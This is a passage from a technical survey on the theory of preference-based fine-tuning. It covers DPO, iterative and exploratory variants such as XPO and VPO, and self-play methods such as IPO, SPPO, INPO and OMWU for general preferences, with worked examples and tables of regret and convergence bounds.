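where v is the value of the game and rₜ is the payoff received in round t. This measures results against the opponent who actually turned up. Regularised regret, by contrast, compares each policy with its worst possible opponent, and the learner chooses both responses.

Zhang reports that Maiti and colleagues proved in 2025 that playing the equilibrium of the estimated game can lead to Nash regret of order √T, even in a fixed game with two actions per player. A standard optimistic algorithm can also have regret of this order. The new algorithm stays near an estimated equilibrium but adjusts its strategy after each action by the opponent. If the opponent favours some actions, these adjustments earn more than the value of the game, and the surplus offsets the estimation errors. The Nash regret is then at most C(A)(log T)², up to a small change inside the logarithm,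 where C(A) depends on the payoff table A.

That dependence is an important difference from the regularised theorems, whose constants are the same for every preference function in the class. The learner must also see what the opponent played. Otherwise, the worst-case regret is again at least of order √T, even if the learner knows the game belongs to a particular finite set of games with two actions per player.

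## DPO and iterative DPO under Bradley-Terry preferences

The algorithms analysed so far fit a reward in every round and then compute its Gibbs policy. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two steps. Iterative DPO repeats the merged step with fresh comparisons.

### From the Gibbs policy to a loss

Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward, as Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) do in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, gives

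r(a) = β log [ πr(a)/π0(a) ] + β log Z.

Any policy with the same support as π0 is the Gibbs policy of some reward, so we can search over policies instead of rewards. This step requires no assumptions about the judge.

The Bradley-Terry assumption enters next. Under it, the judge prefers a response w to a response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels. This matters because Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Putting the remaining terms into the likelihood and changing the sign gives the DPO loss,

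L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log [ π(w)/π0(w) ] − β log [ π(l)/π0(l) ] ),

where the sum runs over the recorded comparisons, w is the response the judge preferred, and l is the other one.

Minimising this loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and then computing its Gibbs policy. This holds if the candidate policies are exactly the Gibbs policies of the candidate rewards and training reaches the minimum. Realizability now means that the class of policies contains π*. Xiong and colleagues suggest that DPO may need more comparisons than training a separate reward model. The number needed grows with the complexity of the class, and a reward for something like politeness can be much simpler than a model that writes text.

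The table gives the loss for one pair at β = 0.1. The first two columns show how much more or less often the policy generates each response than π0 does.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Implied probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| × 2 | × 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.626 |
| × 1/2 | × 1/8 | 0.53 | 0.626 |
| × 1,000 | × 1/1,000 | 0.80 | 0.224 |

The second and third rows have the same loss because only the ratio of the two factors matters. DPO can therefore lower the preferred response's probability, as long as it lowers the rejected one's proportionally more. Mei and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues observed this in practice. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly to ones outside the dataset, as in the counterexample of Song and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues show that even an infinite dataset would not prevent this, because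 it fixes the policy's ratios only among responses that the data policy generates.

In the last row, the policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response by a million to represent a judge who prefers it 80% of the time. If the judge compares a pair ten times and one response wins seven, the loss at the same β is lowest when the policy multiplies that response's odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Usually each pair has only one label, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the multiplier grows. Something else then has to limit the multiplier, such as the policy class or early stopping.

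### Iterative DPO as an approximate oracle

Iterative DPO approximates the online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues with a short loop:

1. Minimise the DPO loss on the comparisons so far, with π0 as the reference.
2. Draw new prompts and sample two responses to each, at least one of them from the updated policy.
3. Collect the judge's labels and add the new pairs to the dataset.

The first step replaces both the reward fit and the oracle that computes the best policy for that reward. Xiong and colleagues treat DPO as one of several ways to approximate the oracle; PPO is another. In their hybrid version, they divided the prompts among three rounds. The first round used an existing dataset, and the other two paired one response from the latest policy with one from π0. Every round trained on all the data so far and restarted from the weights of π0, so optimisation errors in one round did not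 carry over to the next. Researchers usually use the name "online DPO" only for the version with one new pair per round.

The quality of the approximation depends partly on the optimiser. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies policies of the form π0(a) exp(θᵀφ(a)), rescaled to sum to one, where φ(a) is a vector of known features. The DPO loss is convex in θ for this class, so standard methods find the minimum, but they are not guaranteed to do so for a neural network.

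The loop also leaves out the enhancer, which the idealised algorithm uses to choose informative opponents. Instead, it often samples both responses from the current policy, sometimes using best-of-n sampling to make them differ more.

### Keeping or resetting the reference policy

The objective that iterative DPO optimises depends on whether the developer keeps π0 as the reference in every round or replaces it with the latest policy. Xiong and colleagues keep π0, while Tran and colleagues, who developed a similar method at about the same time, use the policy from the previous round.

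Suppose each round fits the true reward exactly. With a fixed reference, every round returns the same Gibbs policy. With a moving one, each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r(a)/β), so after K rounds

πK(a) ∝ π0(a) exp( K r(a)/β ).

This is the Gibbs policy for a KL weight of β/K. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform π0 and β = 1, a fixed reference keeps the probability of the better response at 0.73. A moving reference raises it to 0.88 after two rounds, 0.95 after three and 0.99995 after ten. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total distance from π0, so the effective KL weight relative to π0 depends on the number of rounds.

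For this reason, Xiong and colleagues compare the moving reference to methods that maximise reward without a penalty. Kim and colleagues advise against a moving reference because the policy eventually gives only the highest-reward response and no longer represents how strongly the judge prefers that response. Their objection assumes that the target is the Gibbs policy for the original β. A developer who wants more reward than that policy provides could reasonably use a moving reference and stop after a few rounds, but the guarantees for J at the original β would not apply to the result.

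Kim and colleagues also describe a correction for a related method that fits reward differences instead of preference labels. Before each round, the correction subtracts c log [ πk(a)/π0(a) ] from the reward, which removes some of what the policy has already learned. With c = β, the update is the same as with a fixed reference. For smaller positive values of c, repeating the exact update converges to the Gibbs policy with KL weight c, so the final policy no longer depends on when training stops.

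### A margin for uncertain responses

The same derivation gives a pessimistic DPO for fixed datasets. Suppose the policy should maximise r(a) − Γ(a), where Γ(a) is the uncertainty about response a, already scaled by the width of the confidence region. Its Gibbs policy satisfies

r(a) = Γ(a) + β log [ π(a)/π0(a) ] + β log Z.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, Xiong and colleagues obtain the DPO loss with a margin inside the sigmoid:

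−Σ log σ( β log [ π(w)/π0(w) ] − β log [ π(l)/π0(l) ] + Γ(w) − Γ(l) ).

When the preferred response is more uncertain, the margin accounts for part of the label, so the policy moves less. In the example with seven wins out of ten, a margin of 0.5 reduces the factor multiplying the odds from about 4,800 to 32. When the rejected response is more uncertain, the policy moves further away from it.

The equivalence requires that Γ affect the policy's probability for every response, including those outside the dataset. When a general network minimises this loss, the margin acts only on recorded pairs, but the uncertainty is usually greatest for responses that nobody compared. The method also needs an estimate of Γ, and getting one from several reward models means training the separate models that DPO was meant to avoid.

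### When the good response never appears

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can miss a good response for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

In one example, a prompt has two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 1/2. The reference policy generates A with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner considers only two policies, π0 and the optimal policy π*, and starts from π0.

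In the first round, both samples are B with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. Comparing B with itself makes the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy. Xie and colleagues break this tie in favour of π0. Gradient descent starting from π0 would also stay there, because the gradient of a constant loss is zero. The next round therefore samples from π0 again. For small ε, the chance that A stays unseen for 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%.

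Meanwhile, the learner falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8 in every round. A policy that always answers A gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8, so the optimal value is at least 7/8. The reference policy's value is (1 + ε)/2, which is at most 3/4 when ε is at most 1/2.

The theorem covers values of β below about 0.087, and its constants are conservative. If the rewards are 1 and 0 instead, the same argument works with a much rarer good response, one with probability exp(−7/(8β)) under π0, and the gap is still at least 1/8.

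| β | Rounds in the theorem | Rounds with rewards of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | not covered | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 20 million |
| 0.02 | 259 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 5 × 10³⁷ |

Drawing the second response from π0 would not help, because the current policy is π0 throughout. The greedy sampling of Wu and colleagues can therefore get stuck too, as in the previous section's example. Xie and colleagues add that iterative and offline DPO fail in the same way. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a self-play method under general preferences.

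The example has only two responses and two policies, so it cannot capture generalisation. A language model rarely produces two identical samples, and it may learn from comparisons between mediocre answers what a better answer would look like. Training might then raise the probability of the good response before the model has ever generated it.

### XPO: a bonus inside the DPO loss

Xie and colleagues address the problem with exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds one term to the loss. In each round, the learner compares a response from the current policy with a response bᵢ from π0, and then minimises

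L(π) + α Σ log π(bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the responses π0 has supplied so far and α sets the size of the bonus. The new term lowers the probability of responses that π0 writes often, leaving more for others.

It may not be obvious why this counts as optimism, since the term contains no reward. Recall that the best achievable score under a reward r is β log Z. Averaging the formula for the reward over π0's responses and rearranging gives

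β log Z = E[ r(b) ] − β E[ log ( π(b)/π0(b) ) ], with b drawn from π0.

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so we can shift the reward by a constant to make the average reward of π0's responses zero. The best achievable score under a policy's implied reward is then higher when the policy gives π0's responses less probability. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore selects one whose implied reward allows the highest score.

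In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 at β = 0.1, π0 generates A about once in 6,300 samples and π* generates it 78% of the time. After the first comparison of B with B, both policies have the same DPO loss. The extra term is almost zero for π0 and −1.5α for π*, so XPO switches to π* immediately, and A appears in most later rounds.

If A were no better than B, XPO would still try A, and the labels would correct the mistake. Each comparison of A with B would raise the over-optimistic policy's DPO loss by 0.12 on average, while every round, whatever it compares, would add 1.5α in that policy's favour. The two effects balance when the fraction of rounds comparing A with B is about 12.5α. In the theory, α is proportional to 1/√T, so the number of wasted comparisons grows like √T.

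The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains π* and that no candidate's log-ratio to π0 exceeds V/β in size. If rewards lie between 0 and R and there are N candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy found has a gap of at most a constant times

(V + R) exp(2R) √( C log(NT/δ) log²T / T ).

Here C is the coverability of the class, the smallest number for which some distribution μ over responses satisfies π(a) ≤ C μ(a) for every candidate policy π and every response a. The learner doesn't need to know μ. In the two-response example, C is at most 2 because μ can give each response probability 1/2, whereas using π0 as μ would require a factor of 1/ε. The bound avoids the factor exp(1/β) because it depends on C rather than on coverage by π0.

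XPO's bound still grows exponentially with the reward range R. Its factor of exp(2R) becomes exp(4R) when the bound is converted to a number of comparisons, which is about 55 at R = 1 and 500 million at R = 5. Chen and colleagues later designed SE-POPO to remove this exponential dependence. XPO's objective also lacks the convexity that DPO's has for policies linear in known features, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks.

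Drawing the second response from π0 matters for the proof, though a different fixed policy or a random choice among all past policies can replace π0. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β, even if π0 has good coverage. But in their language-model runs, they drew both responses from the current policy and set α to zero in the last of three rounds, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

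### The same bonus with a calibration policy

Mei and colleagues reached a similar loss by starting from the reward. Their method, VPO, is the one that Li and Yan used to show how optimism can fail. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood with a bonus for rewards under which the best achievable score is high. Such a bonus needs a convention about the free constant. Otherwise, adding 1 to every reward would raise the score without changing the fit, and the bonus could grow without limit. Mei and colleagues therefore require the average reward under a fixed calibration policy, πc, to be zero. The same rearrangement as for XPO then turns the objective into

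L(π) + αβ E[ log ( π(b)/π0(b) ) ], with b drawn from πc.

With πc = π0 this is close to XPO's loss, but VPO draws both responses from the current policy. For rewards linear in d features with weights of size at most B, its regret is of order

exp(2B + B/β) √(κdT),

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio of πc to π0. The exponential factor is about 163,000 at B = 1 and β = 0.1. A sharper proof could not remove the exponential dependence on 1/β in general, because in Li and Yan's example VPO really does stay far from the optimum for exponentially many rounds.

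Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for fixed datasets. The loss rewards the policy for keeping the calibration policy's responses likely. If πc is π0, this term is equivalent to a second KL penalty with the arguments in the reverse of the usual order. If πc is the distribution of winning responses in the dataset, the term resembles Pal and colleagues' remedy for the falling probability of preferred responses. Mei and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to choosing the policy with the best worst-case score, where rewards that fit the data badly are given less weight. Unlike the margin of Xiong and colleagues, this method doesn't require estimating uncertainty. The method's gap shrinks like 1/√n when the data cover the optimal policy and the reward is linear.

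### When sampling from the current policy is enough

Many developers run iterative DPO without any bonus, and it often works much better than DPO on a fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues explain this with the "coverage improvement principle". If one batch moves the policy closer to π*, the next batch contains more relevant responses and so moves the policy closer still.

The analysis covers policies proportional to π0(a) exp(θᵀφ(a)) under Bradley-Terry preferences. In each round, the algorithm draws n pairs from the current policy and minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone, with π0 as the reference. The true parameter θ* has length at most ρ. Since θ is the reward's weight vector divided by β, ρ grows like 1/β for a fixed range of rewards.

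Coverage here compares the features of responses, not their exact wording. It is the smallest number C such that, in every direction of the feature space, the features of π*'s responses vary at most C times as much as those of the current policy's responses. Let C(r) be the largest value of C among policies whose parameters lie within distance r of θ*. C(r) is at most exp(2r) and can be much smaller.

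One round reduces the squared error in θ to a constant times C(r)/n. If that constant is 1 and C(r) takes its worst-case value of exp(2r), batches of 5,000 comparisons give the following sequence.

| Round | Error before | Coverage factor | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 22,026 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 67 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 1.03 | 0.014 |

Drawing all 20,000 pairs from π0 would leave an error of about 1.05, because the factor of 22,026 would apply to every comparison. With batches smaller than about 880, the first round would not be guaranteed to reduce the error.

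The theorem turns this threshold into a condition on the batch size. Up to constants and logarithms, n must be at least

d exp(4βρ) C(ρ) / (λq²),

where q, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the error shrinks in each round. The number λ is the smallest variance of π*'s features in any direction, which must be positive. C(r) must also satisfy a mild growth condition, which the worst case exp(2r) meets. After K rounds, the squared error is at most ρ²q²ᴷ or a statistical error proportional to 1/n, whichever is larger. The statistical error no longer contains C(ρ).

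If βρ is about 1, which corresponds to bounded rewards, reaching an error of ε in θ takes on the order of

max( ρ²/ε², C(ρ) log(ρ/ε) )

comparisons, apart from factors in the dimension. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to samples from π0 needs C(ρ)/ε² in the worst case. The gap in J is at most βε², so both numbers follow the fast rate from the previous section. What online sampling removes is the coverage factor that multiplies this rate.

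This result is consistent with the lower bound of Xie and colleagues, because the required batch is large enough to find the rare response. In the two-response example, let the single feature be 1 for A and 0 for B. Its variance is ε(1 − ε) under π0. Under π* it is at least λ and at most C(ρ) times the variance under π0. Therefore

C(ρ)/λ ≥ 1/( ε(1 − ε) ),

and the batch has to contain at least on the order of 1/ε comparisons. A batch that large very probably includes A. With smaller batches the theorem doesn't apply, and online DPO can remain at π0. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the initial cost is unavoidable for anyone who samples from π0. Their theorem describes how quickly learning proceeds once that cost has been paid, while the lower bound concerns the time before the good response appears.

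The initial data requirement also affects how a developer might divide comparisons among rounds. Progress requires a batch proportional to C(r)/r². With the worst-case coverage from the table, this ratio is about 880 at an error of 5, 7 at an error of 1, and 10,200 at an error of 0.01. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the aim is precision. They prove that if C(r) grows faster than r², shrinking the batches in between makes the total about as large as the first and last batches combined.

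They also propose avoiding the extra comparisons needed at the start by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that spreads the pairs across all feature directions. When βρ is about 1, two rounds of about dρ²/ε² comparisons are then enough, regardless of C(ρ) and λ, with the error measured by its effect on π*'s responses. The lower bound does not apply because half of the pairs do not come from π0 or its successors. However, computing this distribution requires optimising over all possible responses for every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of answers but not for free text.

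## Self-play algorithms for general preferences

Self-play methods extend DPO's direct training on comparisons to general preferences. In each round, the current policy plays against itself, and the update raises the probability of the responses that win.

The theory of these methods covers two problems, which *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls planning and learning. Planning concerns how many updates it takes to reach the equilibrium when the win probabilities are known, and learning concerns how many comparisons it takes when they are unknown. Most guarantees for self-play are about planning. They assume an exact win rate for every response against the current policy, which no developer has. As Nan and colleagues point out, this leaves out the fact that the policy determines which responses the judge compares, so a poor policy also produces poor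 data.

### Mirror descent

The simplest form of self-play replaces the policy with its best response in every round. This spirals away from the equilibrium of the 0.8 cycle at β = 0.1, as an earlier section noted. Mirror descent takes a smaller step by adding a second penalty, for moving away from the current policy πt. With step size η, the update is

πt+1(a) ∝ π0(a)^(ηβ) × πt(a)^(1−ηβ) × exp( η P(a≻πt) ).

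A policy that this update leaves unchanged satisfies the fixed-point equation for the regularised equilibrium. At η = 1/β the middle factor disappears and the update becomes the best response. (Zhang and colleagues write the KL weight as τ and the step size as 1/η.)

For example, in the 0.8 cycle with β = 0.1 and η = 2, let the reference policy π0 be the earlier one, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Against π0, the three responses win 56%, 35% and 59% of the time. The first step multiplies their probabilities by exp(2 × 0.56) = 3.06, exp(2 × 0.35) = 2.01 and exp(2 × 0.59) = 3.25, then rescales them to sum to 1. Against the new policy, the win rates are 53%, 34% and 63%. C's rate rises because A, which C usually beats, has become more common. The second step uses these new rates and also pulls the policy slightly back towards π0.

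| | A | B | C | KL(π*‖πt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.163 |
| After one step | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.123 |
| After two steps | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Equilibrium | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |

A's probability moves away from its equilibrium value at first, but the divergence from the equilibrium falls at each step. Repeated best response instead favors a different option each round, with probability 0.78 on A in the first, 0.66 on C in the second and 0.74 on B in the third.

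Nan and colleagues prove that mirror descent works for any preferences if η is at most 4β/(1 + 4β²). Each exact step then multiplies KL(π*‖πt) by 1 − ηβ or less. At β = 0.1 the largest such step is 0.38, and the factor is 0.962. The divergence starts at 1/(2β) = 5 or below, so about 160 steps bring it under 0.01. The limit on η is a worst-case condition, and the cycle tolerates the larger step in the table. An earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues uses steps that shrink over time and gives

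KL(π*‖πT) ≤ 32 max(βB, 1)² / ( β²(T + 1) ),

where B is the largest log-ratio between a policy and π0. At β = 0.1, this bound needs at least 320,000 steps for the same accuracy. Both results concern planning.

The first step of self-play ignores cycles because it starts at π0 and treats each response's average win rate against π0 as a reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that cycles enter at the second step. The paper measures how far the payoffs are from a sum g(a) + f(b), in which each response contributes separately. When this distance is small, the first two best-response steps capture nearly all the effect of the game. The paper also proves that mirror descent converges exponentially at a rate that depends on this distance, if the developer sets the step size to match.

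Under Bradley-Terry with reward gaps up to 1, win probabilities differ from 1/2 by as much as 0.23, but a sum of one term per response fits them to within 0.02. In the 0.8 cycle, no such sum reduces the largest error below 0.3, the full payoff. Koriyama and Liang divide payoffs by β, so at β = 0.1 the largest error is at most 0.2 for Bradley-Terry and exactly 3 for the cycle. Two rounds may therefore suffice for nearly transitive preferences, but not for a strong cycle under a weak penalty.

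### Why play circles without a penalty

At β = 0 nothing pulls the policy back to π0, and mirror descent circles. When A is common, C wins most often and grows. B then beats C and grows, and A beats B. In the 0.8 cycle the equilibrium π* gives each response a third and ties with every opponent, so one step changes the divergence from it by

KL(π*‖πt+1) − KL(π*‖πt) = log E[ exp( η ( P(a≻πt) − 1/2 ) ) ], with a drawn from πt.

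A policy's own responses beat it half the time on average, and the exponential is convex, so the right-hand side is never negative. The policy therefore moves away from the equilibrium unless it is already there.

The average of the policies can still approach it. Suppose a learner always answers A in the first round, B in the second and C in the third, and then starts again. In every round some opponent beats the learner 80% of the time. Yet the average policy gives each response a third, which is the equilibrium. In general, if π̄ is the average of the first T policies,

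max P(a≻π̄) − 1/2 = (1/T) max Σ [ P(a≻πt) − 1/2 ],

where both maxima run over responses a. The sum on the right measures how much the learner would have gained by playing the single best response in every round. Algorithms that keep this gain growing more slowly than T are called no-regret algorithms, and mirror descent is one. Its average policy has a gap of order 1/√T. Zhang and colleagues prove the same rate for the average policy in the game with a KL penalty.

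Average-iterate convergence is a guarantee for the average policy π̄, and last-iterate convergence is a guarantee for the final policy. The average policy is harder to use in practice because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their output probabilities. A developer would have to store all T models and pick one at random for each prompt.

### IPO and self-play IPO

Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 for fixed datasets. If a policy μ wrote the responses, the best response to μ satisfies

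log [ π(a)/π(b) ] − log [ π0(a)/π0(b) ] = ( P(a≻μ) − P(b≻μ) ) / β

for every pair, because the normalising constant cancels as it does in DPO. One could fit this equation by least squares, but the win rates on the right are unknown. IPO uses single labels instead. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, its loss is

E[ ( log [ π(w)/π(l) ] − log [ π0(w)/π0(l) ] − 1/(2β) )² ].

Each label pushes the log-odds of a pair up or down by the same amount, and for a given pair these pushes average ( P(a≻b) − 1/2 )/β. In the 0.8 cycle, the averages are 0.3/β for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, but the three log-odds must add up to zero, so least squares can fit the averages only approximately. If both responses are drawn independently from μ, the fit gives each response a score equal to its average over opponents drawn from μ, which is ( P(a≻μ) − 1/2 )/β. These scores satisfy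 the equation above, so IPO obtains the right win rates without estimating them.

With unlimited data, the policy that minimises the IPO loss is the best response to μ, but it may do poorly against other policies. In the cycle example, if the responses in the data are sampled from π0 and β = 0.1, IPO gives A a probability of 0.78, and a policy that always answers C beats the IPO policy 72% of the time.

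Self-play IPO, which Calandriello and colleagues studied in 2024, draws both responses from the current policy. If this procedure leaves a policy unchanged, that policy is the best response to itself and is therefore the regularised equilibrium. However, training may not reach this equilibrium. Fully minimising the loss in every round amounts to repeated best response, which spirals away from the equilibrium in this example.

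### Methods that estimate win rates

Several methods take smaller steps but need an estimate of each response's win rate.

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD in the same paper as Nash learning from human feedback. It is mirror descent with a different opponent, a mixture π̃t proportional to π0^(ηβ) × πt^(1−ηβ). The update multiplies the mixture's probabilities by exp( η P(a≻π̃t) ). When the win probabilities are known, the last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues note that sampling from this mixture is harder to implement than sampling from the current model.

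Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues (2024), seeks the equilibrium without a KL penalty. It samples several responses from the current policy, rewards each according to how many of the others it beats, and passes these rewards to a reinforcement learning algorithm. One learner is enough because the two players are symmetric. If the algorithm has low regret, the average policy is close to the von Neumann winner.

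SPPO, by Yue Wu and colleagues (2024), fits the unpenalised mirror step by least squares. That step satisfies log [ π(a)/πt(a) ] = η P(a≻πt) − log Zt, where Zt is the normalising constant. SPPO approximates log Zt by η/2 and minimises

E[ ( log [ π(a)/πt(a) ] − η ( P̂(a≻πt) − 1/2 ) )² ],

where P̂ is the share of sampled opponents that a beats. The approximation is good for small steps, because the win rates average 1/2. With only five sampled opponents, however, P̂ can have a standard error of 0.22, about as large as the difference between A and B in the first step of the cycle example. SPPO's guarantee covers the average policy and requires a number of updates proportional to 1/δ² for a duality gap of δ.

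Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues (2024), fits the same step with a logistic loss on pairs. Let s = σ( P̂(a≻πt) − P̂(b≻πt) ), and let z be the change in the log-odds of a over b from πt to π, divided by η. The loss is

−E[ s log σ(z) + (1 − s) log σ(−z) ],

which is smallest when z equals the difference in win rates. The analysis of DNO bounds the statistical error of one round's fit, provided the samples cover the next policy well enough. It is therefore a learning guarantee, but for a single round.

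### INPO

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, combines IPO's use of single labels with a full mirror step. For a pair of responses, define

ht(π, w, l) = log [ π(w)/π(l) ] − ηβ log [ π0(w)/π0(l) ] − (1 − ηβ) log [ πt(w)/πt(l) ].

Each round draws pairs from πt, collects one label per pair and minimises

E[ ( ht(π, w, l) − η/2 )² ].

When η = 1/β, this update is self-play IPO. When the step size η is smaller, the πt term keeps the update stable and the π0 term supplies the usual KL penalty.

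In the cycle example with η = 2, each label sets a target of 1 for the log-odds of the winner over the loser. The average target is 0.6 for A over B, B over C and C over A. With pairs drawn from π0, the least-squares fit puts A 0.42 above B and C 0.48 above B. These gaps are exactly twice the differences in win rate, as the mirror step requires. The update raises C relative to B, even though B beats C in 80% of comparisons, because the policy mostly answers A, which usually beats B and loses to C. Pairs from another source would weight the opponents differently and give the wrong step.

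Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact mirror step is the only minimiser of this loss when data are unlimited. Their convergence theorems assume that every step is exact. Neither result bounds the number of comparisons needed per round or the effect of accumulated errors.

### Where INPO departs from DPO

In the first round πt is π0, so ht is the same log-ratio that DPO uses. The gradients of the two losses at π0 also point in the same direction, raising the winner's log-probability and lowering the loser's.

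The losses differ once the policy has moved. On a pair with one label, INPO's loss reaches its minimum at a finite target and rises beyond it, whereas DPO's keeps falling. In the earlier example of a judge who prefers one of two responses 70% of the time, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 multiplied that response's odds by about 4,800. If π0 gives the two responses equal probability, one round of INPO with η = 2 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and over further rounds the total factor converges to 7.4. Most of this difference arises because the methods are designed to find different policies, the equilibrium for INPO and the Gibbs policy for DPO.

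Under Bradley-Terry, comparisons from every round are evidence about the same reward, so iterative DPO can pool them. INPO instead fits win rates against the current policy. These win rates change whenever the policy does, so pairs from earlier rounds come from the wrong distribution for the new step.

### Faster planning

Plain mirror descent responds to where the opponent was, and in a cycle that leaves it one step behind. Extragradient methods correct this with a trial step. They first update against the current policy, then return to the starting point and make the real update using win rates against the trial policy. Optimistic methods get a similar effect more cheaply by reusing the previous round's win rates for the trial step:

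log πt+½ = log πt + η P(·≻πt−½) + constant,

log πt+1 = log πt + η P(·≻πt+½) + constant.

For the 0.8 cycle with no penalty and η = 1, a plain step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by about 1.015, and an extragradient step multiplies it by about 0.985. After 100 steps, the plain method is 4.4 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start, while the extragradient method has closed more than three quarters of its initial distance.

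Yuheng Zhang and others applied optimistic mirror descent to preference games in 2025 under the name ONPO, and obtained a duality gap of order 1/T for the average policy. Zhou and colleagues proposed an extragradient method, EGPO, in the same year. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analyse the optimistic update above with no KL penalty, where it is known as optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU). They compare how many updates each method needs to bring the unpenalised duality gap down to δ, leaving out logarithmic factors except in the last row:

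| Method | Updates | Policy covered | Full optimisation in each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | average | yes |
| MPO | 1/δ² | last | yes |
| ONPO | 1/δ | average | yes |
| EGPO | 1/δ | last | no |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | last | no |

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) also uses a KL penalty. Methods with this penalty converge to a regularised equilibrium, so they need a smaller β to reach a smaller unpenalised gap, which slows them down. OMWU does not have this bias towards a regularised equilibrium.

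The theorem's logarithmic rate requires some equilibrium to give every response positive probability, which implies that every response wins exactly half the time against it. The cycle meets this condition. A game fails it if even one response loses to the equilibrium, as a string of random characters would, so the theorem does not cover free text. It also does not cover any Bradley-Terry game with a unique best response, because the only equilibrium is to give that response every time.

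The constants also depend on the game. After an initial phase, the logarithm of the error falls at a rate proportional to ε³, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium the method converges to. An earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues (2020) required a unique equilibrium, and its rate contained exp(−3 log n/ε) for n responses. With ten equally likely responses, ε³ is 0.001 and the older factor is 10⁻³⁰. The initial phase can be long because a response whose probability has fallen close to zero must become common again. If its probability is one in a billion and it wins 60% of the time against the current policy, this takes about 400 steps at η = 0.5. Cai and colleagues (2024) proved that a broad family of methods, including OMWU, has no single convergence rate that holds across all games, even with two actions per player.

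In simulations with games of 10 responses, OMWU's gap shrank exponentially, while the gap for penalised methods levelled off at a value set by β. OMWU also did better than the alternatives in games of 100 responses with a neural network policy. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge, possibly because Chen and colleagues allowed only ten gradient steps per inner optimisation. Even with that limit, these methods took 3 to 10 times as long to run. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

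One gradient step on an IPO-style loss reproduces the required update exactly, but only if each response has its own parameter and the pairs are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. These conditions are far from realistic for text, where, for example, a uniform sample of all strings would contain almost nothing readable.

### The limit set by noisy comparisons

Fast planning doesn't imply fast learning. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, studies an unknown game with d actions per player and no penalty. In each round, the players see both actions and one noisy payoff, much as a developer sees two responses and a label. The algorithm's last policies have a duality gap of order

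√(d/t)

after t rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. A gap of ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² observations, however quickly one could solve the game if its payoffs were known.

The algorithm also turns an average iterate into a last iterate by running a pair of auxiliary strategies in the background and playing a weighted running average of them. Averaging is easy when a strategy is a list of d probabilities but hard when it is a neural network. The dependence on d is a larger obstacle. With ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 300 for three responses and 100 million for a million responses, and a language model has far more possible responses than that. Learning guarantees for language models need a policy class that generalises across responses and data that cover that class.

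### A game in which INPO sees nothing

Nan and colleagues prove that INPO's own sampling may not provide that coverage. Their example has one prompt and three responses, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and A ties with C. The reference policy gives A and C probability ε = exp(−1/(4β)) each and B the rest, for β up to about 0.09.

INPO starts at π0 and draws n pairs. The probability that all 2n responses are B is

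(1 − 2ε)^(2n) ≥ 1 − 4nε.

As in the example for online DPO, comparing B with B gives every candidate policy the same loss, and the proof breaks the tie in favour of π0. If

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β)),

INPO stays at π0 through round T with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1, this bound holds for up to about 6,700 pairs when β = 0.02 and 1.8 billion when β = 0.01.

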